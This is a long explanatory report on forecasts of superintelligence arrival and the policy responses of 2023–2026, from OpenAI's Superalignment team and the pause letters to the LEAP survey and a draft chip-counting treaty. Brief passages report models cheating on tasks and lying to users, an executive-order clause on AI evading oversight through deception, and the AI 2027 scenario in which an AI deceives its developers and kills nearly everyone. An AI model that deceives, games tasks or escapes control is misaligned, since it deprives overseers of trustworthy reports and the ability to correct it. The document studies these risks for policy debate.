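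The three opposed an outright stop, which they said would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. They also opposed licenses or audits for models below a high threshold, and said existing systems posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies. The proposal therefore imposed no burden on OpenAI at the time, though this doesn't prove that it was insincere.

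By the end of 2024, governments had not created an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Quartz pointed out that North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors and left the agency in 1994, and that budget cuts later made it hard for the agency to keep up with inspections.

OpenAI published the second statement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in July. It said that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". The company set up a team to work out within four years how to make such systems follow human intentions, and promised it 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured so far. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human safety researcher and then use large amounts of compute to scale up its work. In a footnote, OpenAI said it was very unsure how fast AI would develop and had chosen to prepare for the harder target, so "this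 decade" was more a planning assumption than a prediction.

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in The Blaze's *OpenAI created the Superalignment team to help keep superintelligent AI safe*. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised compute. Of all the measures taken in 2023 and 2024, the team was the one most openly based on a forecast date, yet it ended without any announcement that superintelligence was now further away.

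### Three appeals, only one with a date

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues circulated a third appeal, the paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), in October 2023, and *Science* published it in May 2024.

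| Appeal | What it asked for | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, if necessary by government moratorium | None |
| Extinction statement | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority | None |
| *Science* paper | At least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethics, mandatory risk assessments, and governments ready to license or halt development | "within the current decade or the next" |

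The pause letter argued mainly from present conditions. It said that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and that the companies were in a race nobody controlled. It proposed that developers and outside experts use the pause to agree on safety rules that independent auditors could check. The only reference to timing is the background assumption that AGI is possible and "sooner than many expected", which the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states while admitting that it might be wrong. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May, including those of Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading company paused.

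The extinction statement called the risk "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 people signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They could all agree because the statement took no position on when superintelligence would arrive or whether AI development should pause.

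To address disagreement about how soon advanced AI will arrive, the *Science* paper proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Developers would also have to make a "safety case", a structured argument that their system keeps risks within set limits. This is easy to do for a weak system, so people who expect slow progress would lose little by agreeing to the rule. Timing still matters because institutions take years to build. The paper compared AI with climate change, which took decades to confront, and warned that for AI "decades could be too long".

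The weak point of a rule that takes effect when AI reaches a dangerous capability is that it needs a test that can detect the capability. Bengio and colleagues concede that current tests can sometimes reveal one but can't reliably rule it out, so they ask for large safety margins and put the burden of proof on the developer.

### What the first official texts gave as reasons

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), begins with harms such as fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs, along with risks to national security. It cites "the rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing" as a reason for the United States to lead.

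Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, its security precautions and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. No publicly known model had used 10^26 operations, so the general threshold was aimed at the next generation. The order's definition of a dangerous model covered help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The order thus officially recognized loss of control as a danger, but only as one of several, and it did not mention superintelligence. Companies remained free to build and release what they liked. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

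Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, delegates met at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, whether people misuse them or fail to control them. The signatories were most concerned about biotechnology and cybersecurity. The declaration doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the closest it comes to a forecast is the phrase "rapid and uncertain rate of change". The signatories promised research and further meetings, and encouraged companies to be open about their safety plans.

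The summit also commissioned a scientific assessment, chaired by Bengio, whose second edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week to test advanced models. The British institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances". That aim is sensible if superintelligence may be near, but people who don't believe so can support it too. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies that backed cooperation between governments and developers. China is not among them. Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model, so both had far less power than the inspectors in OpenAI's proposal.

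At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk that each considered "intolerable" and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below it, as quoted in The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). The signatories listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu. The promise amounts to a conditional pause, the strictest measure that any of these summits produced, but each company chose its own threshold and nobody could enforce it. Fortune's report on OpenAI's broken compute promise appeared on the day the commitments were published.

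Governments meeting in Seoul agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the example of a model helping with biological and chemical weapons, which it could do long before it was superintelligent.

### California's bill and its veto

State senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have turned some of these promises into law. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and submit to outside audits. The bill aimed to prevent harms including mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

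California's legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in risky settings, and he worried about its effect on innovation. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but disputed that size and cost are a good measure of danger. A forecast that superintelligence would arrive sooner would not have settled that dispute.

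### The objection about present harms

Many critics thought that talk of extreme risk drew attention away from the damage AI was already doing. The pause letter's first reference is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Within days of the letter's release, they published a statement against it, arguing that it focused on imaginary future minds and ignored the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. When CNN asked Hinton whether he should have supported Gebru, whom Google had forced out, he answered that such concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines taking over.

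The usual reply was that society can work on present and future risks at the same time. Bengio and colleagues wrote that this is "not a question of either/or", because the two kinds of risk often have similar causes and remedies. An audit, for instance, might uncover discrimination as well as a dangerous capability. The Future of Life Institute likewise said that it cared about bias and misinformation and had supported laws against them.

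The official texts offer some support to both sides. Biden's order devotes whole sections of its principles to workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, so concern about extreme risk did not displace those subjects. The Bletchley Declaration also mentions bias and privacy, but it mostly leaves them to existing international bodies and focuses its own agenda on frontier AI. The critics' best example is OpenAI's statement of May 2023, which called for strict international control of future superintelligence and much lighter regulation of the products the company was already selling.

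## 2024 and 2025: company leaders and forecasters name dates within the decade

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him that spring, published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. The governments that met at Bletchley and Seoul had given no date for superintelligence.

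He measured progress in powers of ten. The training compute of the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms contributed roughly as much again. Turning chatbots into agents that could use tools brought a further gain. He estimated that these gains had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler in 2019 to a clever high-school student in 2023, so another four years should produce something like an expert researcher. Companies could then run millions of copies, which might do a decade of research on algorithms in a year.

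The growth in compute is easy to check, but nobody has a unit for the difference in ability between a high-school student and a researcher, so the date depends on an analogy. Aschenbrenner wanted the laboratories secured against Chinese spies, and he expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He did not conclude that anyone should slow down. He also started an investment firm to bet on AGI, so he stood to gain if investors believed him.

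### Dates from the people selling the technology

Over the following year or so, the heads of the leading companies named dates too.

| Speaker | When | What would arrive | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possibly "a few thousand days" |
| Sam Altman | January 2025 | AGI | "Probably" before January 2029 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" | Possibly 2026, possibly much later |
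| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | "Increasingly likely" by the end of 2025 |
| Elon Musk | December 2024 | AI smarter than all people combined | 2030, with a probability of about 100% |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2025 | AGI | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2030 to 2035, possibly the early end |

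Altman wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)", and added that it might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 is just under fourteen. Counted from the day of the post, that range runs from early 2030 to mid-2038. The forecast would be hard to disprove, and it falls within a decade only if "a few thousand" means no more than about 3,650 days.

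Altman was more definite about AGI, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. But he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and expected a "long continuation" between it and superintelligence, nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's view. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Altman told fans to lower their expectations, after teasers from OpenAI employees had led some to think the breakthrough had already happened.

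Amodei's forecast became firmer when Anthropic repeated it. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) told the White House that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its web page announcing the submission said "we expect" them in late 2026 or early 2027, and cited Amodei's essay. The definition stayed the same: intellectual ability equal to a Nobel laureate's in most disciplines, the use of any computer interface a person can use, independent work lasting hours, days or even weeks, and control of laboratory equipment and robots. This is less demanding than it sounds, because the discoveries that win Nobel Prizes usually take years of work, not weeks. By January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei thought powerful AI might arrive within one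 to two years, which moved his earliest date from 2026 to 2027.

All these speakers had money at stake. Time reported in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and expected no profit until 2029. OpenAI therefore needed investors to believe that something enormous was coming. It had another reason to think about the date, because Microsoft, which had invested over $13 billion, would lose access to its models once OpenAI's board decided that AGI had arrived. The two companies reportedly defined AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Anthropic and xAI were also raising capital. Hassabis, who runs a laboratory that Google can fund from its own profits, gave the latest date for human-level AI, though one case doesn't prove much.

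Legg's forecast is harder to explain by money or fashion, because he had been giving 2028 as his middle date since about 2011. Other forecasters had since moved toward that date.

The writer jessicata collects AI predictions each year and checks the old ones. Most predictions about 2025 had overestimated progress, though people who expect little to happen are less likely to publish a prediction. Musk's claim about AI smarter than any single human was mostly false. Amodei's claim in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months was also mostly false in the sense that matters, although readers argued about what he had meant. Another forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and missed by less than nine months.

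### AI 2027, step by step

The most detailed case for an early date came from people with no AI product to sell. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticize it. In April 2025 he, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two colleagues published *AI 2027* through a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, supported by several technical forecasts.

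The argument starts from the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, timed skilled people on software tasks and then estimated, for each model, the task length at which it succeeded half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2024. In early 2025 it was about an hour. It would have to double a little over seven times to reach a working month, roughly 167 hours. At the slower rate this would happen in mid-2029, and at the faster rate in the late summer of 2027.

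The next step in AI 2027 is a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story, OpenBrain has one by March 2027. Besides extending METR's trend, AI 2027 estimates when AI will master a set of research-engineering tests, then adds time for everything the tests leave out, such as working in huge codebases without clear feedback.

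The forecast then accounts for AI speeding up AI research. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, and divides that time by a speed-up factor: about 5 with superhuman coders, 25 with AI that beats the best human researchers, and 250 with AI that far surpasses them. A step that would take people four years takes under ten months at 5 times the speed, as does a twenty-year step at 25 times. The factor also rises during each step, shortening the step further.

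This takes the story from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, around the end of 2027. The company's AI then appears to be deceiving it, and an oversight committee has to choose between slowing down and staying ahead of China. In the ending where the race continues, AI kills nearly everyone. Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer in May 2025 that he had read the story.

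The year in the title was earlier than the authors' own median. As jessicata notes, they gave roughly 2028 for the superhuman coder alone. An early date also depended on the assumptions that progress on neatly defined test tasks would carry over to real engineering, that AI would acquire the judgment to choose good experiments as well as the skill to program them, and that a shortage of compute for those experiments would not delay the AI researchers for long.

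### The infinite curve, and the authors' retreat

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timeline model, mainly of the shape of its curve. Many of the model's simulations assumed that each doubling of task length would take 10 percent less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The total time for an endless series of doublings, including the first, is then

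4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

After 45 months the AI can complete tasks of any length. The curve would reach infinity in the same month even if the models of 2025 could manage only four-second tasks instead of one-hour tasks. METR's measurement of AI's abilities at the time, which seemed to be the empirical foundation of the forecast, therefore had very little effect on the results of these simulations. The results depended almost entirely on the 10 percent figure, which the historical data did not establish.

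Lifland accepted several of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but defended the accelerating curve. A person who can manage a five-year project can usually manage a ten-year one, so at some point extra length should stop making tasks harder, and the measured length should rise sharply. This is a decent reason to expect the curve to bend eventually, but it gives no particular reason to think that the bend had already begun in 2025 or that it was as sharp as 10 percent per doubling.

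The authors later lengthened their timelines. By November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030". A new model followed at the end of the year. According to jessicata, with every parameter at Lifland's median value, it gave an automated coder in May 2031, a superhuman AI researcher in March 2032 and superintelligence in July 2034. The automated coder now came about four years later than in the story, and the time from there to superintelligence had grown from less than a year to more than three years. The 2034 date was still within a decade, and the group moved its dates earlier again during 2026.

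### Three reasons to expect slower progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They argue that inventing a method, building products on it and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. A model that passes the bar exam can't do a lawyer's job, because most of the job is not like an exam. A hospital or an airline has to learn how a system fails before relying on it, partly through slow and expensive experience in the real world. Companies also have to reorganize their work around a new tool, as factories did for electric motors.

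Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines will pass us. They think the power to change the world is what counts, and that people have always increased this power with tools. They expect AI to be another such tool, and more and more human work to consist of directing and checking it.

The argument about adoption is convincing for hospitals but much less so for AI laboratories. A company that automates its own research doesn't need the cooperation of customers or regulators. Mathematics also has few such obstacles, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did not require an industry to reorganize first. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case for slow economic change than for slow progress in capabilities.

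They therefore argue against restrictions meant to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, which they say would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies, so that a single failure could do more damage. They prefer resilience: stronger defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics, reporting of AI accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and research to reduce the uncertainty. These measures are useful whether or not superintelligence is near, whereas drastic controls would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But resilience would not help much against a system that nobody can control, so the choice still depends partly on how likely one thinks such a system is. Bengio and colleagues had tried to avoid having to settle the same disagreement by proposing rules that take effect only when dangerous capabilities appear.

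Yann LeCun objected that models trained to predict text would not reach human-level intelligence however large they became, because they lack a working model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have taken in from text. He wanted systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world in abstract terms, without trying to predict every detail. In October 2024 he said that getting all this to work could take years, if not a decade, which is close to Hassabis's range, so he doubted the method much more than the date. He had a commercial interest too, first as chief AI scientist at Meta and then, from late 2025, as founder of a company built on his alternative.

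Ege Erdil, then known for his work at the research group Epoch AI, expected the full automation of remote work (any job a person can do at a computer) to take about twenty years. He thought AI still lacked several abilities that people find easy, such as keeping a long project coherent, and that each new ability had so far required a huge increase in compute. That growth can't continue at the same pace for long, since chips, electricity and money all run short. He also doubted that clever software could compensate, because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work.

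Erdil still gave full automation of remote work around a 30 percent chance within ten years, because a simple extrapolation of AI companies' revenue pointed to it. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, so he can't have thought the goal was too distant to pursue. A government that took that chance seriously would probably want to prepare for full automation.

### A panel of 339 experts

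In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began monthly surveys of a fixed group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues published the results of the first three surveys that November in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The paper's co-authors include Narayanan and Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous.

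Unlike the conference surveys, LEAP gives experts background data for each question and exact rules for deciding the answer later. It also pays them $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. This design led to low participation. Only 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists took part, and recommendations from invitees helped bring the total to 339. People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented, at 28 percent of respondents compared with 14 percent of the target group, while employees of top AI laboratories were underrepresented, at 8 percent compared with 18. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the responses to correct for this, and the main results hardly changed.

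One question described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student and handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the "moderate" scenario, it handles almost all such jobs of up to five days. In the "rapid" scenario, AI can surpass the best human minds, compress years of research into days, weeks or months, and write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, while robots fix the plumbing in any home. The average expert's answers were 28 percent for slow, about half for moderate, and 23 percent for rapid.

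Murphy and colleagues at first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and contrasted it with company leaders' expectations of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The press repeated the contrast, as in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The comparison was inexact, because someone could expect Amodei's powerful AI by 2027 and still think that robot plumbers would take much longer.

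### What the 23 percent meant

The survey asked the panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. Their answers were not probabilities of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a participant in an online forum, noticed the difference, and titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Take a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. She thinks that if it happens, 90 percent of the panel will recognize it, and that if it doesn't, 20 percent will choose "rapid" anyway. The institute scores answers by their squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects:

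0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

If it scored them by the absolute size of the error, her best answer would be 20 percent, the more likely of the two results. Her opinion about AI is the same in both cases. Under the same assumptions, a panelist who answers 23 percent would believe that rapid progress has only about a 4 percent chance.

Probably few people did this arithmetic. The scenario descriptions fill more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster admitted to simply giving a probability. If most of the others did the same, the original report was roughly right by accident. Nobody knows how many did, so the 23 percent can't be turned back into a probability with any confidence.

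The institute corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question, saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but the panel's vote can be counted and used to reward good forecasts. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report might well be sound, but wanted the institute to also ask directly for the probability and leave that answer unscored.

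Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that load the dishwasher. Because there was no slower option, panelists may have assumed at least that much progress. One author replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

Answers to other questions, which did not have this problem, still fell well short of the company leaders' claims. The median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2 percent between 2025 and the end of 2030. That was below the 6.8 percent implied by the recent trend, but Musk had suggested that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. On average, experts gave a 32 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel this question again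 in 2026.

The panel's four professions gave similar answers, and superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts. That similarity seems to count against the idea that insiders know something others don't, though only 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Caution did not always make the panel more accurate. The median expert gave AI a 20 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof ten months after the report.

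## 2025 to early 2026: proposals for a ban, a treaty or deterrence, and governments that preferred speed

A near date for superintelligence is not by itself a reason to delay it. To get from the date to containment, a person needs something like four premises:

1. Superintelligence may arrive within N years.
2. Nobody will know how to control it by then.
3. Governments need years of lead time to act.
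4. Governments can enforce a delay at an acceptable cost.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rely on all four in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which presents a draft treaty.

The word "may" makes the first premise hard to reject. Even Ege Erdil, who argues for slow progress, put the chance of fully automating remote work within ten years at about 30 percent. Superintelligence would presumably come later, but the question here is whether the chance is worth preparing for. Scher and colleagues don't commit to a date, but they note that some independent experts' median dates for AI that automates AI research fall between 2028 and 2033, and that superintelligence might follow within months or a few years.

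Scher and colleagues base the second premise on how companies make these systems. An automated process sets billions or trillions of numbers inside a model, so engineers can't simply write in a goal. Users still find ways around the companies' safeguards, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. These failures show that nobody had solved the problem by 2025, but they are weak evidence of how long a solution would take. Perhaps AI itself could do the research, as OpenAI's Superalignment team had hoped. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on. They admit that they do not fully defend the premise, but they think they don't need to, because even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be too great a risk to accept.

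### An agreement that takes eight years

If governments had begun work on an agreement in 2025 and needed eight years to negotiate it, ratify it and set up inspections, it would take effect in 2033. The eight years are an assumption, since no government has ever negotiated a treaty like this one.

The 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A straight line between those points rises by 2 percentage points a year, so by 2033 it reaches

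10% + 6 × 2% = 22%.

On these figures, there is about a 22 percent chance that HLMI comes before the agreement. A forecaster whose median date is 2030 must put that chance above 50 percent, because 2033 is later than 2030. Other lead times give other answers:

| Years needed from 2025 | Agreement takes force | Chance that HLMI comes first, from the 2023 survey | The same for a forecaster with a 2030 median |
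|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2029 | 14% | Below 50% |
| 8 | 2033 | 22% | Above 50% |
| 15 | 2040 | 36% | Further above 50% |

The straight line is a slight simplification, since the survey's own curve had already reached 20 percent in 2031, which would put 2033 at about 24 percent. The difference between HLMI and superintelligence matters more. The same researchers' median answers about what follows HLMI imply only about a 3 or 4 percent chance of superintelligence before 2033, so eight years might look tolerable to a typical researcher if the ban covered only superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues want to stop AI before it can automate AI research, which could happen earlier than HLMI. The example also treats the agreement as useless until 2033 and fully effective afterwards, and it leaves out the possibility that frightened governments would negotiate faster.

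As the example shows, the sooner superintelligence is expected, the more urgent a treaty becomes and the less likely it is to be ready in time. An eight-year negotiation would finish too late if superintelligence arrives in 2027, and there is no hurry if it arrives in 2100, so the case for starting a slow negotiation is strongest for dates in between. Someone whose median forecast is 2030 has reason to look for something faster than a treaty, or to give up on delay.

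### The same date as a reason to race or prepare

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence by the end of the decade and concluded that the United States should build it before China. Anyone who reasons this way rejects the fourth premise because they think China would not stop. They must also doubt the second, because building superintelligence first is of little use to a country that can't control it.

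Some officials in the Biden administration took short timelines seriously and still put competition first. In the podcast episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, the journalist Ezra Klein introduced Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, as someone no AI company was paying to say that AGI was coming. Buchanan had been central to the administration's efforts to stay ahead of China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, did not dismiss short timelines or threats to human survival, according to the host's summary in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He still preferred managed competition with China to either an arms race or a grand bargain.

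Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman took the opposite view in "The Manhattan Trap", which the Washington Examiner summarized in *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. They used game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because it raises the risk of a war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy. They can agree with Aschenbrenner about when superintelligence will arrive, but they disagree with him about what the winner of the race would get.

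Governments could also respond to a near date by strengthening their defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend for quite different reasons. Scher and colleagues support such work but doubt that it would be enough. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may give attackers the advantage, and even where defenders eventually gain it, they may do so late. For example, an AI could find the weak points in a country's power grid before another AI has helped to repair them all.

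### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports the project and scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably".

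The pause letter had asked for at least six months, whereas this prohibition has no fixed end and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to lift it. It would not apply to existing products or to new AI that falls short of superintelligence. Timing is part of the case, as the statement's introduction mentions that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade". But this date is the companies' own goal, and the statement cites no survey or forecast. The dangers in the introduction range from the loss of livelihoods and liberty to extinction.

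Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, among the signatories. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organizers' own polling found 64 percent agreement and 5 percent support for the status quo. The exact figures deserve some caution because campaigners chose the question, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

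The main objection is that the statement provides no way to enforce the prohibition. A month earlier, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) had made the general point in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. The organizers can reply that they wanted to publicize how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, not to write a law, and that others could then work out the details. Scher and colleagues offer their treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

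That answers the complaint about enforcement, but the first condition is still vague, because nobody has said who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus or how many dissenters would rule one out. Researchers' forecasts differ so widely that broad agreement on safety might take decades, and critics could fairly call the result a permanent ban. Many supporters would presumably accept that if the alternative were to build superintelligence while experts still disagreed about its safety.

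### A treaty based on counting chips

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium, with principles borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues work out the idea in much more detail. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its governing council, and other powerful states could join them later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the agreement has to cover the whole world.

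The draft would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval and supervision, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is one hundredth of the level at which Biden's order required companies only to report. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the limit to train, so the draft would forbid companies to repeat even training that others had already done. People could keep using existing models.

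To verify all this, the coalition would track AI chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of these expensive, specialized chips, and few companies make them, so officials could track new ones from the factory. To look for existing chips, they would use intelligence agencies, electricity records and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have physical access to monitored data centers to check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. Outside those centers, nobody would be allowed to assemble more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s running at half their top speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

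But better methods can make up for fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for the eight years of the earlier example, the requirement would fall by a factor of 3^8, or 6,561. A run of 10^24 operations in 2033 would then match one of about 6.6 × 10^27 in 2025. To hold models at the level 10^24 operations could reach in 2025, the coalition would have to lower the limit to about 1.5 × 10^20, which those 16 chips could perform in under three hours. A long negotiation therefore lets AI get ahead and makes the eventual treaty harder to enforce.

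For this reason, the draft would also restrict research on more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so interviews and whistleblowers might catch violations. The coalition would permit work on narrower systems such as self-driving cars. If a country refused to cooperate, the coalition would begin with export controls and sanctions and could go on to disrupt that country's projects. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving control problems.

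Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train its successors, which takes much more intrusive inspection.

The main objection is that neither Washington nor Beijing wants such an agreement. Scher and colleagues concede this and acknowledge serious drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, the world would lose useful technology, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. They reply that leaders would act if they understood the risk, and that states could meanwhile begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, as they have in arms control. They answer the worry about authoritarianism by arguing that the present course might leave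 between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

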